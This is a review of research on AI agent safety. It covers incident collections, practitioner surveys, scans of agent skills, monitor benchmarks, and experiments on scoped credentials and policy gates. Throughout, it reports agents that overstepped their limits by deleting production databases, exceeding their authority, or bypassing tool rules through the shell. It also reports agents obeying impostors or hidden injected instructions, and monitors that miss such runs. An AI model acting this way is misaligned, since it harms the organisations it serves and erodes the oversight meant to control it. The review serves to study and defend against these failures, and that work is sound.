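### Collections of reported incidents

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for the security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) counted 188 cases between September 2023 and May 2026 in which an AI system harmed a company's production systems with no attacker involved. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group 7,246 public records, then reviewed the results by hand. The largest group of severe cases, 65, involved deleted data or code. In almost all of these, a coding agent had access to a shell or a code repository and could run destructive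 commands without a confirmation step.

The total is only a rough count. The three main categories add up to 218 cases, and the post doesn't say whether some cases count twice. The text gives 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm, while the chart gives 69 and 10. The collection is also broad, including stalled robotaxis and a customer service database open to the public. An alternative version of the post, also by Halamish and Tokarev, says PocketOS permanently lost recent data, although Railway had recovered the database a month earlier. Cyera also has a commercial interest, since *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) links the company's writing on such incidents to the launch of a product, Agent Guardian.

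In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to find 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and to compare each one with the most detailed source available, such as a company's own account. These comparisons led to corrections in 76 records and showed that 2 conflicted with their sources, including the Swedish television deletion. Of the 199 incidents that met the study's rules, 72 caused harm in real use, and 62 of those had no attacker. The most common causes among the 72 were acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database (23), and "unchecked authority" (21), which covers high-impact actions for which a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope.

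The figure of 21 probably understates how often broad access contributed. When a report named several causes, the study recorded the one closest to the agent's decision. An agent that uses an account-wide token to delete the wrong database would presumably count as "wrong target", and the figures would omit the token's role. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. AI models assigned them, and when another model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, it chose the same cause for 55.

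Attacks make up most of the research demonstrations but not most of the reported harm. Of the 199 incidents, 89 were demonstrations by researchers on shipped products, and 76 of those were prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Only 2 of the 72 harmful incidents were prompt injection. Attacks may not be rare, though, because a company notices a missing database sooner than a copied one, and victims of a quiet theft may never report it.

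Counts of data loss also depend heavily on what the collector looks for. Channel Dive reports that StackGen, another vendor, reviewed almost 180,000 public records and found at least nine cases since last year in which agents wiped data, deleted databases or destroyed live systems. Wang, Alam and colleagues found 32 cases of data loss, and Cyera's text gives 65 deletions. These counts cover different periods and use different definitions, so they don't conflict, but none is a reliable total.

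Both larger collections show a steep rise in incidents. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a jump from December, which they attribute to the greater freedom companies gave agents. In the other study, eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. But more use and more publicity would also raise these counts. If companies ran ten times as many agents and each was half as likely to cause an accident, the number of accidents would still rise fivefold.

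In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 public disclosures from 2022 to September 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. They state that the catalogue can't be used to estimate failure rates or how well controls work. It contains 92 safety failures without an adversary, 87 of which did real harm. The catalogue also covers robots and vehicles, and only 38 of the 92 failures involved a generative AI system that took the action itself. The researchers disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells agent security products.

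The registry has a field for the agent's access to tools, but the entry is "unknown" in all 487 records, so the public reports in the catalogue are not enough to determine how many of the agents had more access than they needed. In 390 of the records, the sources also don't include what any control did.

Reports by users of coding agents contain more detail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of weaknesses that could lead to this. It named the model as a cause in 168 reports and the surrounding software in 218, so at least 96 involved both. In 77 reports, the agent used a shell command to do something that the rules on its built-in tools forbade or didn't cover. For example, an agent barred from opening a file with its file reader can often print the same file from the shell. Of the reports with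 a clear outcome, 40% described losses that nobody could fully reverse.

In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) examined what users thought would protect them by reconstructing 30 episodes from public complaints about the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In 17, the control existed and worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One person kept safety rules in a project subfolder, where they loaded only if the agent opened a file with one particular tool. The agent edited files through the shell instead, so it never received the rules, and a corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed. Yan chose episodes with detailed records, so the 17 of 30 doesn't show how common the problem is. Such a misunderstanding is a class 1 cause because a normal trace doesn't show that the user is relying on a rule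 the agent hasn't loaded.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, contains 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. None of these agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44. The list can't include misconduct that nobody discovered, and a monitor may catch an act too late to stop it. Still, an agent that knowingly exceeds its task often leaves signs of this in its trace, but one that mistakes the live database for a test copy may leave none.

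### What developers and security staff report

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, ran online in January 2026. Of the respondents, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require, though only 21% agreed strongly. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure agents' credentials, so it doesn't show what share of agents or companies have the problem.

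According to the summary, 68% of organisations "cannot clearly distinguish" what agents did from what people did. The figure covers everyone who didn't choose the top answer, "very clearly", so it presumably includes some who can tell the two apart fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed they could trace an agent's actions to the context or person behind them.

The questions about everyday practice are more useful, because respondents could have looked up the answers. Agents used shared service accounts at 43% of organisations, and 31% let agents work under a human user's identity. An agent that logs in as an employee can open whatever that employee can, and the database records its actions as the employee's. Only 18% of respondents said that an agent's access typically depended on the agent's own permissions. A third didn't know how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials,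 and another 9% said rarely or never.

Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The description of the method omits how the Alliance recruited the 228 respondents, so the uncertainty is larger than the margin of error of about six points either way that a random sample of that size would have. Also, 18% of respondents said their organisation used no agents. If they answered the later questions too, some answers don't describe actual deployments.

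For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agent products, each for about an hour. Nineteen raised the problem of inaccurate models, whose errors compound over many steps. Ten mentioned attacks on or damage to the tools and data an agent can reach, and eight worried that agents would break their own policies. The interviews centred on principles each developer had picked from a list, so the numbers don't measure how many products have each problem.

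Developers typically wrote an agent's policies into its prompt, so the policies worked only if the model followed them. One developer said that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". The security team for another developer's product had caught an IT agent trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer.

The developers prioritized risks that threatened the product's performance, its adoption by users or the business. They were more reluctant to add protections that delayed a release, made the agent less useful or seemed to be someone else's job. Many of the protections they used limited the agent's freedom, and the developers lacked reliable ways to test whether a protection helped. This pattern resembles the drift that Rasmussen described. IBM had an AI ethics board and governance tools, and all 35 developers had already worked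 on agent risks, so the average company may well do worse.

### Scans of skills and agent software

A scan can find a dangerous permission or a code fault before anything goes wrong. Several recent scans cover agent skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that users install to teach an agent a task. A skill runs inside the agent's existing session and can use the agent's files, network access and credentials.

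In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) profiled 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in July and August 2026. They had an AI model read each skill's files, and ran skills in a sandbox without preselecting suspicious ones. About one skill in twenty looked malicious, but half showed evidence of being able to run shell commands, 31% of sending data over the network and 13% of reading credentials. The sample left out the most popular skills and those nobody used, so the percentages don't describe the marketplaces as a whole. The scoring rules are also proprietary, which makes the results hard to check.

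Users can't learn much about these abilities from a skill's own description. Authors may list the tools a skill uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header had such a list, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. Only about 5% of these skills, then, had a list that didn't understate what they could do. In at least one major agent, listing tools turns off the confirmation requests for them and leaves every other tool available, so the list doesn't limit which tools the skill can use.

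Two skills that each look safe can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent with one skill that only reads files and another that only uses the network could send private files to a stranger. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) defined ten forbidden combinations of abilities and scanned 1,520 skills from the marketplace ClawHub to find out how common such pairs are. Individually, 651 skills passed, making 211,575 possible pairs. The scanner flagged 47,075 of those pairs, or 22.25%.

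Most of these flags were false alarms. The scanner matched patterns in text and code, so a skill could trigger it just by mentioning a network request. The researchers checked 200 flagged combinations by hand, with help from two AI models, and estimated that 18.2% of all such flags pointed to real risks, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. Under a further assumption, about 4% of all pairs are risky. Ten skills form 45 pairs, so a user who installed ten of the individually safe skills at random would have about two risky pairs. Real users don't choose at random, and the study doesn't show which skills they install together.

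The researchers then asked models to download a program and run it, with selected pairs of skills installed. Claude Haiku 4.5 began the sequence in all 39 direct trials and completed it in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. Compliance was highest when no skills were installed, which suggests the agent's ordinary tools were enough to do the harm. So the scan shows what an agent could do with a set of skills, but it's poor evidence of how much those skills add to the risk.

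Other faults lie in the program that connects a model to its tools. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for finding such faults in the source code of agents that run on a user's own computer. They based the rules on 229 published security advisories about one such agent, OpenClaw, and tested them on 217 later ones. One standard scanning tool found 13.8% of the later faults with its usual security rules and 75.1% with the new ones. On current code, however, the new rules raised many false alarms that people had to sort through. The test also covered only faults that had already been published.

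Such an audit could catch a permission check that runs after the action it is supposed to control. In an ordinary trace, where every action is allowed, the late check would look the same as a timely one. Similarly, a skill might contain a script that reads stored passwords only when a login fails. A scan of the skill's files can find the script before the first run, while someone watching the runs would not see it execute until a login failed.

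Watching a run can reveal things that a scan misses, such as code that a skill downloads only after it starts, or a model's decision to refuse. It can also show that a setting doesn't work. In one of Yan's episodes, a developer wrote rules to stop Gemini CLI from deleting branches of code. The tool listed 14 blocking rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice. A scan that read the list would have passed this setup, but a single attempt to delete a test branch would have exposed the fault. Neither method reveals much about the company, such as whether a credential in a nearby file grants more access than it should. Zhang and colleagues' audit excludes faults in the surrounding deployment.

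### Approval requests as a safeguard

Many companies rely on a person to stop an agent that has too much access. In Baron's survey, 53% of respondents reported human approval or review for high-impact actions, second only to policy restrictions at 59%. But Zhong and colleagues report that frequent approval requests interrupt people's work, so users often approve everything without looking or turn the requests off, a setting some call "YOLO mode". Their collection of failures doesn't measure how common this is.

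Even an exact approval rate would be a poor measure of safety. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 5 of them are harmful. A user who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%, and a user who refuses only the 5 harmful requests has a nearly identical rate of 99.5%. For the same reason, OpenAI's test of its automatic reviewer on synthetic harmful requests is more informative than the share of real requests the reviewer approved. A company could test its human approvers the same way, by occasionally adding a harmful request that can't run and counting how many people refuse it.

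Zhong and colleagues give an example of a request that even a careful approver would probably accept. An agent asks to run "cargo build", an ordinary command for compiling a program. If one of the program's outside components is malicious, the command could also read the user's login key and change the user's settings, but the request shows only the command. The approver then has a class 2 problem, just as a monitor would.

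Some agent actions run without a person's approval, either because a skill approves its own tools or because users sometimes turn off approvals completely. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who turned off approvals to work faster, in environments that held credentials for production databases. While debugging, two of their agents deleted tables from production systems. Both were scratch tables that the developers had planned to rebuild, so the company lost nothing and didn't treat the deletions as security incidents. But nothing would have stopped the same command from deleting an important table.

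The incident registry offers little evidence that approval works. Real harm occurred in 8% of its records about generative agents that needed approval and in 54% of those about fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading this difference as an effect of autonomy, because the approval group had only 25 records, and 23 of them were researchers' demonstrations or reports of security flaws, which rarely involve real victims. The other two both involved harm.

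### Where the studies agree and what they leave unmeasured

Excess access appears in all three kinds of study. Most of the surveyed professionals believe it is common, seven in ten of the profiled skills have at least one powerful ability, and unchecked authority is a leading cause in the incident data. Security vendors have a commercial interest in several of these results, but university researchers who studied incidents and skills also found serious problems that involved no attacker. The incident collections corroborate one another less than their number suggests because they draw on many of the same public sources and repeat the same famous cases.

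Coding agents dominate the incident collections, but the most common kind in Baron's survey was the task automation agent, which 67% of organisations used, compared with 50% for agents that help developers. Coding agents may be more dangerous, since they can run almost any command, but their users also report problems in public. Of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If an insurer's agent sends a letter to the wrong address, the customer is unlikely to report it there.

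None of these studies measures how many working agents have credentials that exceed their tasks, or how often such agents cause harm compared with similar agents on narrower credentials. A company could start to measure its own share of such agents by comparing what each credential allows with what the agent has used over several months. Someone would need to check the results by hand, because an agent may need a permission it rarely uses, such as one for restoring a backup. Comparing rates of harm requires data from many companies, including those that had no accident.

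The published results also don't show how many companies have recently restored a backup or practised shutting an agent down. Baron found that 29% of respondents were very confident they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, and another 35% were moderately confident. OpenAI's incomplete shutdown in July suggests that such confidence is less reliable evidence than a drill.

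## Experiments on monitors and on restricted permissions

Experiments let researchers run the same task with and without a control, a comparison that surveys and scans lack. They have tested two kinds of control for dangerous actions. Monitors are meant to detect the actions, while narrower permissions make them fail even if nobody notices them.

### Monitors tested on finished runs

Most tests of monitors use records of agents at work. The monitor labels each record safe or unsafe, and researchers compare its labels with the correct ones. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses ATBench, which has 250 safe and 250 unsafe records. AI models invented the tasks and wrote the records, which average about nine turns. Four AI models labelled each record. They agreed on 273, and people spot-checked a fifth of those. Two experts separately reviewed each of the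 other 227.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.6% | 18% |
| AgentDoG (smallest version) | 95.6% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.8% | 6% |
| ShieldAgent | 58.4% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.8% | 0% |

The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall. Llama Guard 3 did badly, probably because Meta built it to screen conversations, not long runs with tools. AgentDoG had an advantage because its developers trained it on records produced by the same process as ATBench's, though with different tools. The same version of AgentDoG caught only 77.3% of unsafe runs in another collection, ASSE-Safety. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro helped label ATBench, so the test partly compares their answers with their own labels.

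ATBench sorts unsafe runs into 14 kinds of failure, but the main comparison gives one recall figure for all of them. The best version of AgentDoG identified the correct kind of failure in only 32.4% of unsafe runs, and GPT-5.2 in 20.4%, so a person who received the alert would often start with the wrong explanation.

Simple rules can raise many more false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test on AgentDojo, a widely used set of office and banking tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. General-purpose monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. If harmful runs are rare, false alarms would far outnumber real alerts even at AgentDoG's 10% false-alarm rate.

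ATBench also lets the monitor read the whole run before it answers, so a monitor gets full credit for flagging a deletion that has already happened. *HINTBench* (2026), which covers failures without an attacker, comes closer to live monitoring because it also tests monitors on partial runs. But when a monitor has to locate the risky step, any answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct. In a live system, a monitor that is three steps late could report a deletion instead of blocking it.

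### When the same action can be safe or unsafe

Suppose an online shop's agent publishes a spring-sale update to a product page. Publishing breaks the shop's policy if the update lacks the required approval, but the publish command is the same either way. For *LatentRiskBench*, Cong, He and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of runs like this, one safe and one unsafe, that end with the same action. The pairs are an experimental version of the example of two firms and one delete command.

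A checker that read only the final action flagged 9% of the violations, but only by chance, because it could not distinguish the two runs in a pair. The benchmark's own auditor, which also read the earlier steps and records such as approvals and recipients, flagged 96% of the violations and 6% of the safe runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, the figures were 97% and 18%.

Cong and colleagues also tested existing guardrails on these 100 violations and on 54 easier ones. The table shows the share of violations that each guardrail missed.

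| Guardrail | Short or visible in one step | Visible in the final action | Dependent on earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 50% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67% | 92% | 100% |
| Rules for single steps | 13% | 76% | 100% |
| Rules for the run so far | 17% | 50% | 92% |
| Language model as judge | 10% | 25% | 67% |
| GuardAgent | 8% | 17% | 39% |

A monitor therefore needs more than access to the earlier steps. The rules that checked the run so far had that access but missed 92% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, because they had no way to infer the steps' combined effect. GuardAgent, which uses a language model to reason about the run, still missed two in five.

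These results somewhat exaggerate the difficulty. Cong and colleagues wrote the violations to make the last action look harmless, so the 9% partly reflects their design. They also used their auditor to decide what the other guardrails had missed, although its verdicts agreed well with human reviewers' (a kappa of 0.88).

Cong and colleagues' second test used four weeks of records from a real marketing agent. Only 8% of its workflows ended in a policy violation, but the auditor judged that violations remained in 61% of the risky runs, such as one where a draft containing internal prices was about to go to an outside marketing platform. Each check took a median of 0.43 seconds and cost $0.0028, or about $2,800 per million actions. That is fast and cheap enough to hold the more serious actions until the check finishes. But they ran the audit on old records, so they didn't test what happens when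 it blocks a working agent.

### Why the benchmarks leave out latent conditions

The correct answers in a benchmark usually come from what happened during the run. ATBench counts a run as unsafe only if someone can observe unsafe behaviour in it, so the label can be determined from the trajectory alone. *LatentRiskBench* uses more information, but each violation still has to be detectable from the earlier steps and the records supplied with them. An approval that nobody gave would qualify, but an untested backup would qualify only if a record showed that it was untested.

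Three other benchmarks from 2026 test agents instead of monitors, so they have no recall or false-alarm rates, but they label harm in a similar way. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) planted malicious content in 328 office tasks, for example in an uploaded file or a web page. It included a case only if observable evidence could settle whether the agent had behaved unsafely. Across 20 combinations of models and agent software, 68.0% of 6,560 runs were unsafe. In 97% of the unsafe runs, the agent also finished its assigned work, so someone who checked only the finished document would probably have noticed nothing.

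*EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) ran 450 tasks with nine combinations, and attacks succeeded in 37.46% of the 4,050 runs. It counted only harm that had occurred, whereas Zhou and colleagues also counted attempts, which may explain part of the difference. It also recorded Windows process and network events, because an agent's own trace may not show everything a command did. These records give a fuller view of the run, but they do not reveal a weakness that did no harm during it. Neither percentage estimates the risk in ordinary use, since every task contained an attack and *EvoRiskBench* kept only attacks that had worked in at least two of three trial runs.

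*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a category of failures that need no attacker, such as an agent's mistakes on an ambiguous task. It too scores what the agent did.

Under rules like these, the furniture shop's email about the sofa would count as a safe run, even though the agent's credential gave it access to every customer's record. A monitor that flagged the run would lose points. This scoring is reasonable for a test of monitors, but a score of 96% is not evidence that a monitor would catch 96% of the causes of accidents. The benchmarks also leave out class 4, since the monitor is always on and the test ends when it gives its verdict.

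### The eleven cases in *Agents of Chaos*

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, and a virtual machine each. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.6 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, could run any shell command and rewrite their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

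*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) later compared the resulting eleven cases with RiskGate, its proposed system for governing agents while they run. RiskGate allows an action only if the evidence that the agent is working properly outweighs an estimate of hidden risk. The estimate rises if the agent's mix of actions changes, if the system blocks one group of people more often than others, or if ordinary steps form a suspicious pattern, such as five transfers of $4,800 to one account when transfers of $5,000 need a second approval.

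| Case | What happened | RiskGate's claimed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent wiped its own email setup to protect a stranger's secret, but the email survived on the server. | Partial |
| 2 | Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and one handed over 124 email records. | Partial |
| 3 | An agent refused to reveal a social security number but sent the whole email that contained it. | Partial |
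| 4 | Two agents kept answering each other for at least nine days. | High |
| 5 | About ten emails with large attachments put the owner's mail server out of action. | High |
| 6 | The model's provider cut off replies on politically sensitive subjects. | Partial |
| 7 | A researcher used guilt to make an agent delete memories and agree to leave the server. | Partial |
| 8 | An impostor copied the owner's display name, and the agent deleted its files and gave the impostor control. | Partial |
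| 9 | Two agents taught each other how to download research papers. | Low |
| 10 | An outsider edited a rulebook that an agent followed, and the agent removed people from the server. | Partial |
| 11 | An impostor had an agent email a false accusation to all its contacts. | Partial |

Ten of the eleven cases are clear failures, and Case 9 was mostly a success. Eight of the ratings are "partial". Marín and Chaudhary based all the ratings on argument, matching each case to a part of RiskGate that might respond to it, and left measurement to later work.

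Some of the ratings look generous. The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), or fewer than 300 an hour. A detector that looks for unstable behaviour could easily treat such a slow, steady exchange as normal. For case 6, the table relies on the component that compares how often RiskGate blocks different groups of people, and it is hard to see how that would detect a reply cut off by the model's provider. In cases 8 and 10, RiskGate would look for changes in behaviour after someone had taken control of the agent. That might limit the damage, but it would be a class 3 detection, too late to save the first files deleted.

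*Agents of Chaos* doesn't show how much restricting permissions would have helped either, because all the agents had broad access. A server that accepted administrative commands only from the owner's permanent user number would probably have stopped the impostor in case 8. When the impostor first tried in a channel the agent already knew, the agent compared the user numbers and refused, but it accepted the impostor in a new private channel, where it had no record of the earlier attempt. Restricting permissions would have helped less in case 3, because an agent that manages someone's email has to be able to read and send it.

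Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen and didn't try to estimate how often they do. The agents also resisted several attacks, including more than 14 versions of an attack that used fake system commands.

### How permission limits work

The simplest design gives the agent a new credential for each task. When a customer emails the furniture shop, ordinary software looks up the account for that address. It then requests a token from a credential service that allows access only to read that account's record and expires after ten minutes. The agent uses the token for its lookup, and the database rejects requests for any other record.

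The agent must not set the limits on its own permissions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that older security systems trusted a program to hold its own credentials and narrow them before passing them on. An agent that has been tricked could keep the broader credentials, so trusted software outside the agent has to set the limits. Even then, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated request may lead that software to grant more than the user intended.

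That paper also lists several places to apply limits. Software can restrict which tools the agent sees, whether the current step may use them, the details of a call, such as the recipient or the amount, and the data that comes back. It can also stop an agent from passing its full access to a helper agent. Choosing which database an agent can access is therefore only part of limiting its permissions. PocketOS, for example, discovered that its token for managing domains could also delete a volume.

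A second design checks each action against a policy outside the model. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) divides the work among a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. The planner submits each proposal as a structured form, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a complicated shell command. If the gate approves, it issues a credential that works once and only for the exact bytes it approved, so nobody can swap in a different command afterwards. The gate is also a kind of blocking monitor, but it checks whether a rule allows the action, which is often easier to determine than whether the action looks harmful.

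CaMeL, a 2025 design, deals with malicious instructions hidden in data. For example, a user might ask an agent to send the latest invoice to her accountant, when a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to send every invoice to a stranger.

1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the supplier's email. It writes a short program that finds the latest invoice, extracts it and sends it to the accountant.
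2. A second model reads the email and extracts the invoice. It has no tools, so even if the hidden instruction fools it, it can't send anything.
3. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every tool call. If a recipient's address came from the supplier's email, the policy can refuse to send private files there.

The email can still affect the data, for example by giving a false amount, but it can't add a step to the program.

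### What the limits achieved and what they cost

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested task-scoped credentials with five models on 128 scenarios. He recorded each model's request once, then submitted it with a broad credential and with three kinds of narrow credential, so any difference in the outcome came from the credential and not from chance variation in the model. He also ran a smaller test on six AgentDojo tasks. Jing tested the policy gate on 313 cases.

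| Test | Harm without the limit | Harm with the limit | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagverdiyev, 128 scenarios | 8.9% to 37.8%, depending on the model | 0% | Final answers not scored |
| Hagverdiyev, AgentDojo | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 | Tasks completed: 5 of 24 without, 6 of 24 with |
| Jing, policy gate | 98.3% | 7.7% | 11.1% of legitimate actions refused |

The zeros are impressive, but they result partly from the test design. If the harmful action in a scenario lies outside the task, a correctly scoped credential has to block it, so the main test mostly confirms that the credentials work as designed. It doesn't show how often a real company would set the limits correctly. The AgentDojo test is also small. Even if the true success rate were 5%, 24 independent attempts would have about a 29% chance of producing no successes. The agents also completed so few tasks under either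 credential that the test could hardly have detected a loss of usefulness.

Jing's result includes a realistic drawback, wrongful refusals. If each step of a ten-step task had an independent 11.1% chance of being wrongly refused, about 69% of these tasks would have at least one wrongful refusal. Users refused that often may well ask for a broader policy. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real implementation, 7.6% succeeded, which is close to the main result, but the attacks that succeeded often differed between the two tests.

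*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the AgentDojo attacks and completes a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning. CaMeL probably suits the invoice task better than debugging, where an agent often has to read something before it can choose its next step.

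Asking an agent to plan first achieves much less. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 100 requests, each with five attacks. The attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against agents that decided step by step and 79.05% of the time against agents that wrote a plan first but were not forced to follow it. CaMeL was tested on different tasks and attacks, so the gap between the two results is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that enforcing a plan matters more than writing one.

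Training can also make a model use less of the access it has. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks. Its rate of safely completed tasks rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and actions beyond its authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These figures come from the training run that Tu and Tu selected. The improvement is large and didn't make the agent less useful, as refusing tasks would. But the agent's credential is unchanged, so any remaining mistake can still do all the damage the credential allows.

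A model that usually resists attacks can have the same problem. In *EvoRiskBench*, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 only 4.44% of the time, compared with 58.81% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But attacks that used instructions from a remote source to make Opus 5 destroy an important asset succeeded in 17 of 30 runs.

### Detection and restriction compared

The experiments favour restriction over monitoring for actions that a task never needs. A narrow credential blocks these actions even when the trace looks normal, whereas a monitor has to classify each run correctly. More capable models are also becoming harder to monitor, but a database can reject a forbidden request in the same way whichever model sends it.

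Most of this evidence comes from attacks, but most of the harmful incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues collected had no attacker. Credentials and policy gates should also work well against ordinary mistakes, because they apply whatever the reason for a request. CaMeL's separation of plans from data may not work as well against them. The PocketOS agent chose the deletion itself, without encountering malicious instructions, so a planning model could have made the same mistake. A scoped credential would have helped only if the agent couldn't have found the broad one in another file.

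Restricting permissions also fails when the task requires dangerous access. An agent that clears old simulation results from a supercomputer must be able to delete results. A credential can confine it to one folder, but not to the files in that folder that researchers no longer need. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) points out that on such systems, account-level security may register only valid credentials and permitted commands, even after an attacker has redirected the agent. Limiting the agent to actions that serve its task would be more useful, but the measurements for this don't yet exist, so the paper proposes a benchmark.

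A monitor with the right records can help in these cases, and some of its findings can be turned into permissions. In the spring-sale example, the publishing system could refuse any update that has no recorded approval. An agent that sends order notices could have a tool that writes only to the verified contact on the order. *LatentRiskBench* also includes harder cases, where harmless details become sensitive once the agent combines them or where the agent gradually drifts from what the user asked. No single permission covers these cases, so a monitor that follows the whole run is probably the better tool, if the trace contains enough information.

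Few experiments have tested organisational controls for agents. The studies above vary the monitor, the model or the credential, but not who receives an alert or whether that person may stop the agent. A company could test the effect of that authority by telling a random half of its on-call teams that they may stop any run without asking, sending staged alerts to all the teams, and measuring how long each half takes to stop the run.

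## How to decide where a control belongs

A company that is about to connect an agent to its ordering system should use the system's design to decide which controls it needs, rather than wait for an accident. For example, if the agent's credential can delete supplier records and also gives access to the only backup, one bad command could destroy both. This kind of analysis is good evidence that a failure is possible and often suggests a fix, but it says little about how likely the failure is.

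A company can use Koch's method to decide where to enforce a rule it already has. It can work out which rules it needs with STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis, which starts from a loss the company wants to avoid.

### From a policy to a control

Companies often take their AI policies from standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI systems or NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, points out that these contain no rules that software could run. A company can follow one and still have an agent with no effective checks on what it does. Koch's method for closing the gap has five steps:

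1. State the objective in ordinary words, such as "large purchases need approval".
2. Rewrite it as seven fields: the principal (who acts), the action, the resource it affects, the condition, the decision, the evidence the control leaves, and the owner. The decision can be to allow the action, deny it, pass it to a person, rewrite it or only log it.
3. Score it on six criteria for runtime enforcement.
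4. Assign it to one or more layers: governance (ownership, thresholds and exceptions), design time (credentials, tools and sandboxes), runtime (checks while the agent works) or assurance (logs, audits and incident reviews).
5. Confirm that the control has a named owner and leaves evidence.

The six criteria, which draw partly on Schneider's work on enforceable policies, favour a runtime check when:

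- the harm has to be prevented before the action runs;
- software can observe the necessary facts beforehand;
- the rule is exact;
- applying it takes little social or ethical judgement;
- mistakes are hard to undo;
- the result leaves clear evidence.

Koch's example is a procurement agent that searches approved suppliers' catalogues, compares quotes, drafts purchase orders and asks for approval. It has five requirements.

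| Requirement | Suitability for runtime | Where Koch puts the control |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved suppliers receive orders | High | Design time: limit the supplier directory. Runtime: check the supplier's ID |
| Purchases above EUR 5,000 need human approval | High | Runtime: approval gate |
| The agent can access only the systems it needs | High to medium | Design time: narrow credentials. Runtime: authorise each tool and action |
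| Supplier ranking is fair, explainable and open to challenge | Low | Design time: design of the ranking. Assurance: audits. People review exceptions |
| Every change can be attributed and replayed | Medium to high | Runtime: record the actions. Assurance: keep and replay the records |

Software can enforce the first requirement at runtime by looking up the supplier's ID before it creates the order. The third is less exact than its rating suggests, since people can disagree about which systems the agent "needs". Someone has to list those systems at design time before software can enforce the requirement. The fifth has to start at runtime because actions must be recorded as they happen, but replaying and reviewing the records comes later.

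The approval rule fits the seven fields easily. The procurement agent (principal) creates (action) a purchase order (resource). If the total is above EUR 5,000 and nobody has approved it (condition), the software holds the order and requests a person's approval (decision). It then records the approver's name and the time (evidence), and the head of purchasing is responsible for the rule (owner). The total is available before the order goes out, and comparing it with the limit takes no judgement. A supplier that has received the order may hold the company to it.

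An exact rule can still be too narrow. The agent could split a EUR 12,000 purchase into three orders of EUR 4,000 to stay under the limit, so the rule should cover the total ordered from one supplier over, say, a week. Koch also requires that people can tolerate the check, although this isn't one of the six criteria. If 200 orders a day exceeded the limit and each took three minutes to approve, the approvals would take ten hours a day, and someone would soon raise the limit or start approving orders without reading them.

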